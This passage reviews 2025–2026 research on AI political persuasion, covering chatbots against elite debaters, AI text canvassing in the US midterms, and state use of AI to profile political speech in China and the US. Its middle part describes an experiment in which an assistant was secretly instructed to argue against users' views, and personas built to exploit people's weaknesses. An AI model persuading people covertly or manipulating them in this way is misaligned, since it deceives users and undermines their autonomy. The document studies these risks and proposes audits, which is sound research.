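The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The loss for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss, especially since GPT-4.1 had also done worse with this instruction in the first experiment.

The researchers then had language models identify ten persuasive strategies and rate how strongly each appeared in 4,790 conversations. Naming sources and citing numbers had almost no association with opinion change. Calls to action, such as urging people to ring their state representative, had the strongest association. GPT-5 made them often when it had only the plain instruction. This does not show that calls to action persuade people, because a chatbot may suggest ringing a representative only once the person seems to agree.

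In these experiments, the models argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. The paper mentions only one conversation in which a model, Claude, refused and set out both sides instead.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A skilled person in conversation is a harder comparison for a chatbot than a short video, which can't answer questions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with several groups of people over 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the experiments on political opinion, they discussed one of ten UK policies, while the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

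The researchers tried to give the human side a good chance. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and their median experience was about 10,000 conversations.

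| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, compared with an estimated 9.9 points for the most persuasive person, a coached debater. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

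For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a practice tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

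Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies made much more difference. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The final experiment measured behaviour through real donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £820,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. However, giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than changing one's vote, and participants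 could not hear or see the canvassers.

### Why volume might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead in the contest to the amount of information it supplied. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the restrictions. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

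Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7. If rapport were the main source of the AI's advantage, one would expect the opposite pattern.

Models use the same style even when nobody asks them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined everyday conversations with five models and found persuasive techniques in virtually all of the conversations, mostly appeals to logic or numbers. This finding and the weak results for moral reframing and personal data make it unlikely that current chatbots rely on a hidden psychological technique.

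The evidence for volume is incomplete. The restrictions changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so their effects can't be separated. Long, fast replies may also leave people less time to think of objections. When the researchers analyzed the number of words and the number of claims together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion, but they had not assigned it at random.

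The March 2026 results are the main counter-evidence, since they showed GPT models becoming less persuasive when instructed to use information. One possible reason is that newer models already supply plenty of facts. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model made 2.01 claims per message when given the persuasion prompt from the Levers study, compared with 0.70 in that study. This would explain why the instruction no longer helps some models, but not why it hurts GPT-5.

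Information may also work differently for actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act. In the donation experiment, the researchers therefore told the AI to focus on what a donation would achieve. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms the researchers asked about, including emotion, so the donation result does not isolate the effect of facts.

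Even if volume is the cause, the contest data can't show how it works. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion as rational when people weigh relevant claims, and as manipulation when it exploits a mental shortcut.

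Either way, participants had little chance to check what they read. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would mean about one every 23 seconds. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. These conversations fall short of Simon's standard of reasons that people can inspect and reject, even if every sentence can be checked in principle.

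### Earlier studies that found parity

Earlier evidence did not show that language models were more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared the two directly. The models were more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point, and the true difference could easily be zero.

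The studies behind the average differ widely, and the average is dated because the search for studies ended in May 2025. Of the 12 comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single message instead of a conversation. A model has little opportunity to use its speed when it sends one message of ordinary length. The 2026 contest also ended in a tie when the model's speed advantage was removed, so the two results are compatible.

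Hölbling and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which conversation gave machines an advantage over single messages. But that model estimates six numbers from only 12 results, and it rates GPT-3 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is a reason to distrust it.

Earlier findings on personalisation also conflict. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues for the claim that personal data increases the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. However, that figure comes from comparing GPT-4, when given personal data, with human debaters, so it combines any benefit of the data with any advantage of GPT-4 over humans. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with tailored messages succeeding in some cases but adding little in other large studies.

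*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared generic donation appeals with appeals tailored to the recipient's demographic group in two experiments. The tailored messages raised more than the generic ones in one experiment but not in the other, and messages tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. A campaign that infers people's characteristics from their writing will make some mistakes, and these could cancel out a gain as small as the one in the Levers study.

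### What happens after the survey

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the contest again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The remaining 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote, but a campaign that talks to people in spring would probably lose most of the change by autumn.

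Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect. Most participants in these experiments heard one case on one issue, while real voters would also hear from the other side between conversations.

The participants were also unusually available, since they were paid to spend several minutes in a conversation meant to change their minds. Results outside such settings are less clear. Kalla measured a large effect from a single openly persuasive chat but little effect from eight weeks of covert persuasion, and campaigns have only recently begun using AI to exchange text messages with voters.

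All the conversations took place in writing, which favors an AI that can produce 300 words in a second. In speech, the AI would lose much of its speed advantage, and a human speaker's voice and manner might matter more. The contest also matched strangers with strangers, so it provides little evidence about how a chatbot would compare with a friend or a trusted local politician.

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them appears to make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* finds this effect when persuasive intent is disclosed, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) finds that a short warning before the conversation helps protect people. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not been shown to weaken it on its own. Participants in the Levers and *Nature* experiments knew they were talking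 to an AI and were still persuaded. A useful disclosure rule would therefore have to cover the chatbot's purpose as well as the fact that it is an AI.

The experiments produce material that someone could misuse. To train its reward model, the Levers team needed a record of thousands of conversations, each marked with how far it changed a person's mind. For the 2026 contest, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body where several of the researchers work, let them publish the measurements and 24 example conversations, but not the other transcripts. It withheld those because they often contain personal data and others could use them to train persuasive models.

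## AI text canvassing in 2026 and the test of covert persuasion

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns tried persuasive chatbots on voters. Unlike the paid participants in experiments, these voters could delete the messages unread. In the same months, a team of political scientists tested how well a chatbot could persuade people who were already paying attention to it if it had to hide its purpose.

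### How campaigns used the chatbots

According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns used language models to text voters, giving the models approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The models could hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns used them to record what voters cared about and, in some cases, to try to change voters' minds.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used the chatbots even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people did not want. He told CBS News that the decision was probably the most complicated of his campaign, and that the chatbots were another way to make people feel "seen and listened to".

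*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes three companies that sell AI text canvassing, Convos, Vector Political and Akillion. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and an AI model takes over if the voter replies. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, and by July 2026 it had about half of the 100 or more campaigns it wanted for that year. Its clients supply the candidate's biography, policies and events, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

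Akillion's product, built with the texting company Subtext, answers in the candidate's voice. Subtext advertises it as needing no manual oversight, although it passes sensitive conversations to staff. Nathan Rifkin, who helps run a progressive texting company, told Javaid that people can lead such chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things", which is worse when the words appear to be the candidate's.

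Campaigns also get information from the replies. In KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, Tom Carroll of Convos says his company tells campaigns which questions, concerns and frustrations voters raise most often. Javaid describes bots learning what each individual voter wants from a representative, which campaigns use to shape later messages. Neither article includes how long the companies keep the conversations. Every conversation is tied to a phone number, so a campaign could probably link the answers to a named voter.

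Suppose a voter writes that she opposes a new data centre because her water bill would go up. The reporting shows that software records concerns like hers, but not that it separates the claim from the reason, which would be argument mining. A campaign that did keep the reason could later send her a message about data centres that mentions only water bills.

Some recipients knew they were texting with a machine. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to send undecided voters messages supporting Chris Taylor. One message, reproduced by Wisconsin Public Radio, introduces its sender as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". Convos encourages this kind of disclosure but does not require it, though California and North Dakota do. Josh Justice, whose company sells conventional political texting and competes with companies that offer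 AI texting, thinks campaigns should not use generative AI to talk to voters at all, even with a disclaimer.

### How many voters replied

Published reply rates range from under 1% to 10%, and most come from people with a commercial interest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites CBS News' report for a 1.7% rate in one campaign but does not name the campaign, so the figure may not be Parsi's.

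| Campaign or company | What the figure covers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts | over 10,000 replies from over 1.1 million people | about 0.9% |
| Vector Political | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | replies from targeted voters | 1.7% |
| Akillion and Subtext | highest response rate | 4.77% |
| Vector Political, general claim | people who respond | 5% to 10% |

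Vector's two figures can both be true if it texts the same people repeatedly. If each person received five texts, 2.5 million texts would have reached 500,000 people, and 25,000 conversations would be a 5% response rate. The higher figure may also include people who wrote back only to make the texts stop.

Only 10% to 20% of the people who replied to that one campaign stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to Tadepalli, and an hour of texting can include long gaps. None of these figures measures persuasion. Taylor won her race easily, but about 99% of the people who got the texts never replied, and there is no comparison between recipients and similar voters who weren't texted.

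### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company could secretly instruct its AI assistant to favour a policy, and it wouldn't have to win people's attention by text because they already use the assistant. Kalla, Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski built an assistant to test this in the summer of 2026. It had web search and a voice mode, and it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5.

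The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For about four weeks, participants used the assistant for paid tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then assigned 3,160 of them at random to three groups for eight weeks:

- **Covert:** 1,422 people used an assistant with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
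- **Open:** 632 people used the ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.
- **Control:** 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant and had a final conversation about something non-political.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. When such a subject came up, the covert assistant was supposed to add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation. Unlike the forum users in the Zurich experiment, all participants had agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information.

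| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a scale from 0 to 100 | about 1 point | about 12 points |
| On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.069 standard deviations. On the yes-or-no question, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

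The effect was small partly because the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mention the policy. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested economic topics to discuss. Exposure nearly doubled, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention. Even when the assistant raised the subject, it did not always argue its side, partly because its messages against basic income often began by conceding the policy's benefits.

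Kalla and colleagues estimated the effect on the people whom the arguments did reach. Among those who completed the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation with an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure can't be the whole explanation. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views did not move further.

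An earlier test on the same platform had a different result. The researchers paid all participants to discuss social media's effect on mental health with an assistant. Some assistants were secretly instructed to argue that the effect is good, while the others gave a balanced account. The covert instruction shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and undetectable after nine. Secrecy therefore doesn't prevent persuasion when the conversation is about the subject. The people most exposed to a secretly biased assistant would be those who ask it about politics, and only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms.

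The covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Kalla and colleagues think the risk of losing customers would discourage a company from trying this. They also propose independent audits, which could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers. Auditors would need accounts with different political histories, because a chatbot that argues against each user's view could look balanced on average.

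The design probably made covert persuasion easier in some ways, because participants had to hold ten conversations a week to be paid and the topic was unusually favourable. It probably also made persuasion harder, because the researchers kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to persuade. A determined company might use a stronger instruction and train its models for the task. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect on views of basic income lasted.

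### From replies to changed answers

Text canvassing is closer to the open conversation than to the covert assistant, since the voter can usually tell which side the sender is on. Combining the 1.7% reply rate with the 21-point effect illustrates how low reach shrinks a large effect. If a campaign texts 100,000 people, then

100,000 × 0.017 = 1,700 people reply

1,700 × 0.21 = 357 people change their answer

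That is about 0.36% of the people texted. The figure relies on several assumptions that are probably false, so it is not an estimate of what any campaign achieved. One is that everyone who replies completes a full persuasive conversation. If only 10% to 20% do, the result falls to between 36 and 71 people. Another is that a voter's choice of candidate is as easy to change as an opinion on basic income. A third is that the people who reply start out on the other side, though many may already support the candidate.

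The 21 points are also a net figure, so some participants may have moved away from the chatbot's position while more moved towards it. The effect may fade before people vote.

The calculation could also be too low. It assumes that people who never reply are unaffected, but some of them read the first text. Some who reply may also repeat the arguments to friends.

### The dispute over real-world influence

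Tadepalli argues that experiments test persuasion in "easy-mode", because participants have volunteered their attention and treat the chatbot as a trusted source. Simon shares the concern about attention and cites an estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the difference in cost between a chatbot's time and a canvasser's.

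In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to impressions of real-world influence than to experiments. On a broad definition of persuasion, which includes winning attention and building relationships, Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. But Linch thinks experiments may understate what the models can do, because ethical rules prevent researchers from using tactics that a real manipulator would use. The invented rape survivor in the Zurich experiment is the kind of tactic Linch means.

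Kalla and colleagues acknowledge that small effects can still decide a close race. An extra 357 votes would be enough in some local elections. But the other side can send texts too, and the advantage then depends on the difference between the two efforts.

Better models do less to answer the objection about attention. Hackenburg and colleagues had already shown that AI can beat champion debaters, and an even better argument has no effect on someone who deletes the text message. A change in habits could matter more. If more voters ask their usual assistant whom to support, whoever controls that assistant will have a chance to persuade them, which the covert chatbot seldom had.

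The most effective uses may still be secret. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that his clients avoid publicity, partly because they don't know how the public will react. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) notes that Donald Trump's campaign appeared to neglect data in 2016, and that its work with the firm Cambridge Analytica on voters' social media data became known only later. A technique may therefore be in use even if nobody has reported it, but there is less reason to infer that it works, since campaigns can keep ineffective tools secret too.

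A similar caution applies to foreign influence operations. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. But the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and the ones it missed may have been more skilful.

### What the midterm polls can show

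Tadepalli's most ambitious argument uses the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Tadepalli reasons that if AI messaging had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

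The inference has several weaknesses. Polls miss only the persuasion that happens after the last interviews. If advertisements had won over voters in September, the October polls would already have reflected the change, and it would not have caused a surprise on election day. Polls also go wrong for other reasons, such as misjudging who will vote. If those errors favoured Republicans by five points and AI messaging then gained Republicans one point, the polls would still have underestimated Democrats by four.

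Spending on AI-generated advertisements is also a poor measure of persuasive conversation. KSL's examples include a fabricated video of Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic candidate, which contains no argument like those the chatbots made in experiments. Democrats and their allies, including Parsi and the group that supported Taylor, were also using text chatbots.

Above all, the expected effect is too small for polls to detect. In the illustration, 357 people in 100,000 move from no to yes. Even if a campaign texted every voter in a two-candidate race, the same shift in votes would raise one side's share by only 0.36 points and its lead by about 0.7, which a four-point polling error could easily hide. The results count against a late ten-point swing to Republicans from AI messaging, but such a swing was already very unlikely given the reply rates.

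A randomised trial would be better evidence. A campaign could randomise the people who reply, giving half the persuasive chatbot and half a chatbot that only explains where and when to vote. With 1,700 replies, a 21-point effect would be easy to detect if most of those people also answered a survey. A much smaller effect would at least show how far the experimental results overstate the effect of persuasion by text. Texting one random group and leaving another alone would be far more expensive and impractical, because the campaign would need survey answers from about 300,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 points.

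## State profiling of political speech

While campaigns record people's political opinions to win votes, governments may do so to answer critics, find protesters or decide which foreigners can stay in the country. Since 2025, leaked documents, lawsuits and reports by OpenAI have described efforts in China and the United States to use AI for these purposes.

The information such a system can extract from a post depends on its method of analysis. A keyword search for "Hamas" would flag the invented post "Hamas has ruined Gaza, so its leaders should resign" regardless of its meaning. Stance detection should mark the post as against Hamas, and argument mining would also extract the writer's reason, that Hamas has ruined Gaza. A government that only wants a list of opponents needs stance detection at most, but their reasons become useful if it wants to argue back.

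### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University followed a link from a colleague to 399 pages of Chinese documents that appeared to come from inside GoLaxy, a data company in Beijing. He asked Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, for help. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that Benson was "very skeptical" at first. New York Times reporters reviewed the documents, and the newspaper's *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) says an employee unhappy about wages seems to have leaked them. Axios could not verify them for *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) because they were still unpublished. Vanderbilt has since released the archive, and Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* presents it as evidence that others can examine.

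The documents describe large-scale data collection, including 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese platform WeChat and four million posts from X. GoLaxy claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. All the representatives listed are Republicans. It also claims to track more than 2,000 American political and public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The documents don't show what GoLaxy does with the politicians' profiles or how detailed they are, so some could be little more than public biographies.

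Goldstein and Benson's essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), mentions profiles of over 5,000 Taiwanese accounts and maps of Taiwanese government institutions that give each one's political leanings, attitude to China and GPS coordinates.

GoLaxy's Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, is supposed to act on such information. According to the documents, it can track general shifts in opinion and the arguments of particular influential people, then write posts that support Beijing's views or counter its critics. Goldstein and Benson also describe artificial personas that adapt to a person's values and weaknesses during a conversation, but acknowledge that the documents contain no examples of these conversations.

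Nothing reported from the documents shows that following someone's arguments involved argument mining, in which software separates claims from premises. An institution's attitude to China is a stance, which a program or a human analyst could have recorded. A language model can write a rebuttal using only the post it is answering.

Goldstein and Benson write that GoLaxy has already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but the evidence is mixed. According to the documents, the company identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts while trying to counter opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law, and used fake profiles to spread its own version of events. That was two years before ChatGPT was released, so the campaign almost certainly did not involve the adaptive AI conversations that make the documents alarming. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, GoLaxy recommended messages and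 bot networks that could exploit divisions between the parties. The New York Times found it unclear whether GoLaxy's GoPro system had ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically. Former US officials saw no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States.

There is also little evidence that GoLaxy's efforts have succeeded. During China's Covid lockdowns, the company used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's pandemic policies, but public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon those policies. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of what the company can do now.

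More recent research also suggests caution. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) places GoLaxy in a large Chinese industry that sells opinion monitoring to courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices as well as to the police. Ohlberg finds that fully autonomous systems are mostly still in testing, and that most products help human commenters coordinate. Each of GoLaxy's fake accounts posts from a single device and keeps to one time zone, which makes the accounts harder to detect but also harder to multiply. The company struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money.

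GoLaxy describes itself as an independent business and denies building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, working on Hong Kong or Taiwan, or collecting data aimed at US officials. But after the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website. Former US officials said American spy agencies had information confirming its work for China's security services. This evidence supports the documents' account of GoLaxy's customers, but not the company's claims about how well its technology works.

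### Monitoring tools described by OpenAI

OpenAI can see what users ask its models to do, so it sometimes learns of projects that outsiders would not hear about. Three of its reports, *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) and *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), describe systems that users, probably in China, wanted to build or sell. OpenAI banned these users.

| System and date of report | Intended purpose | Help requested from ChatGPT |
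|---|---|---|
| "Qianyue" assistant, February 2025 | Find discussions of Chinese politics on foreign social media, especially calls to attend human rights protests | Sales descriptions and corrections to code |
| Social media "probe", October 2025 | Scan six platforms for "extremist speech" and for ethnic, religious and political content | Promotional material and project plans |
| Uyghur warning model, October 2025 | Compare transport bookings with police records to predict travel by people classed as high-risk | A written proposal |
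| Alert system, June 2026 | Collect "harmful" material posted by "key persons", analyse their videos and send risk alerts | A design concept |

OpenAI could see these requests but not what the users did afterwards. It could not confirm that a Chinese government entity had used the probe or the Uyghur warning model. Qianyue's promoters claimed that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain, but OpenAI could not verify their descriptions of the tool.

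OpenAI learned that Qianyue was probably meant to run on a small version of Meta's Llama, the model named most often in the code. If someone ran that model on their own computer, banning the ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped the tool. ChatGPT was also of limited use to the people planning the alert system in 2026, giving them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

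The descriptions are vague about the type of analysis, and none mentions claims and premises. A keyword search could find many calls to protest, while a language model could also recognise ones that avoid the obvious words. The probe looked for broad categories of content, and the "semantic analysis" planned for the alert system could mean anything from labelling topics to detecting stance. The Uyghur warning model did not analyse speech.

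Some of the same users also produced propaganda. The accounts behind Qianyue had ChatGPT write short comments about Chinese dissident groups, though OpenAI could not find these online. The accounts behind the alert system produced comments and cartoons criticising US technology policy, which fake accounts posted on X, where they got little or no response. This does not show that any one program did both monitoring and propaganda.

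The strongest evidence of actual use is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. According to these reports, one province had 300 operators, and the operations used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. Teams in the province had also experimented with Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1.

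OpenAI could not confirm which models the teams had used, but it found online activity that matched some of the other claims. One report described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such a hoax was spreading. Another report described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. OpenAI could not check events like this, and its account does not show that AI identified her.

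Sales pitches and reports to superiors are also likely to be exaggerated, and not only in China. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes OpenAI's October report on a Russian group that used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. However, the Chinese status reports include some unflattering numbers. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 of which had over 300 shares or comments.

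OpenAI's evidence is also limited to people who chose to use an American model. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concludes that the Chinese monitoring projects the company found that year looked like the work of individuals, not institutions. An agency that ran everything on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's reports.

### AI screening of student visa holders

In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke" with the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. It is clearer that the programme exists than how it works. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a database of US policy changes, it aimed to revoke the visas of foreign students who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. AI would review students' social media for sympathy with Hamas after its attack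 on Israel on October 7, 2023. Officials would also search government databases, news reports and lawsuits by Jewish students for visa holders arrested in connection with protests.

Other accounts describe wider criteria. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents opponents of the programme in court, lists "pro-Hamas" sentiment, "antisemitic activity" and conduct showing a hostile attitude. These are different tests, because a student who condemns the war in Gaza may oppose Hamas, and a student hostile to the US government may have no opinion about the war or Hamas.

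*'Catch and Revoke' Program Takes Off*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Lewis, explains that AI tools scan social media, news reports and other public information and flag people for further investigation. It reports about 300 visa revocations under the programme, but that figure does not show how many of those cases began with a software flag rather than an arrest or a news report.

Sympathy for Hamas is a stance, so the programme's stated aim requires stance detection. None of these accounts identifies the model or gives its error rate, so the software might still rely on keywords. They also don't describe any analysis of argument structure or any messages written to persuade the students. As reported, the system is used only for monitoring, and officials impose the consequences.

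Three labour unions challenged the programme in a federal court in New York in October 2025. The Intercept (2025) reports that theirs was the first lawsuit against the surveillance itself, as earlier ones had challenged visa revocations. The unions allege that the government monitors the online expression of every visa holder and noncitizen in the country, focusing particularly on people connected to universities. They also describe a "Tiger Team" of Homeland Security analysts who compile records on speakers the government dislikes. They want the court to stop the programme and bar the government from relying on the records.

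The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists the case, *UAW v. Department of State*, as in litigation and records no ruling on the programme, so the allegations about the programme's scale remain unproven. The project's newest entry on the case dates from August 2026.

Two related cases concern visas but not AI screening. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a challenge to the mass cancellation of student visas and immigration records, according to The PIE News' *US court rejects Trump bid to dismiss lawsuit over visa revocations* (2026). The same month, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which had criticised the Zurich experiment, sued over a policy of denying or revoking people's visas because of their work involving social media platforms. Bloomberg Law's *State Department Sued Over Visa Policy Tied to Social Media Work* (2026) reports the coalition's claim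 that the policy deters independent research and violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A system that looks for a rare opinion can seem accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a government screens a million people, and 1% of them hold the view it is looking for. If the software detects 90% of those people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags 9,000 people correctly and 49,500 wrongly. These numbers are invented, because none of the organisations described here has published its own.

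| | Number of people | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the view | 10,000 | 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000 |
| Do not hold it | 990,000 | 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500 |

The share of flags that are right is

9,000 / (9,000 + 49,500) ≈ 15%

The software's overall accuracy of about 95% is misleading, since a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99% of the million people correctly. For even half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

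Even an error rate of 5% per person is hard to achieve. If the software reads 100 posts by each person and flags anyone with at least one suspicious post, it must misread no more than about one innocent post in 2,000 to stay within that rate, assuming its errors are independent. The modest scores on stance tasks in tests by Ajjour and colleagues give little reason to expect such accuracy.

A second check would help. If a reviewer examined every flagged person with the same error rates, and made mistakes unrelated to the software's, 8,100 correct flags and 2,475 wrong ones would remain, so about 77% would be right. In practice, a sarcastic post that fools the software may also fool a hurried official, especially one who knows the software has flagged it. The reviewer would also wrongly clear 900 people the software had correctly flagged, in addition to the 1,000 it missed.

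### Security and free speech

The US government defends Catch and Revoke as a national security measure. Sympathy with a terrorist group can be an early sign of danger, and officials could read the same public posts without AI. The State Department also told consular officers in March 2025 to check student applicants' social media for terrorism-related grounds to refuse them entry. Software that finds a few posts worth reading would save officers a lot of work.

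Chinese authorities justify monitoring as a way of maintaining "social stability". As Ohlberg explains, the Communist Party treats public anger as a threat to its power, and officials' careers suffer if they fail to contain it. Early marketing for GoLaxy's monitoring system used the 2008 Sanlu milk powder scandal as an example. A government could use the same software to find parents' complaints about contaminated milk and act on them to protect children, or to suppress those complaints to protect itself.

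The free-speech reply is that holding or expressing an opinion is not evidence of a plot. Officials can investigate someone who sends money to Hamas or plans an attack without ranking a whole population by its political views. The unions' complaint notes that the First Amendment applies to everyone who lives in the United States, not only to citizens. Screening for opinions may also be poor security work. In the example above, investigators would have to look into 49,500 people flagged by mistake and would miss 1,000 who hold the view. Most people who hold an objectionable view never commit violence, so even a correct flag may not help investigators find someone who will.

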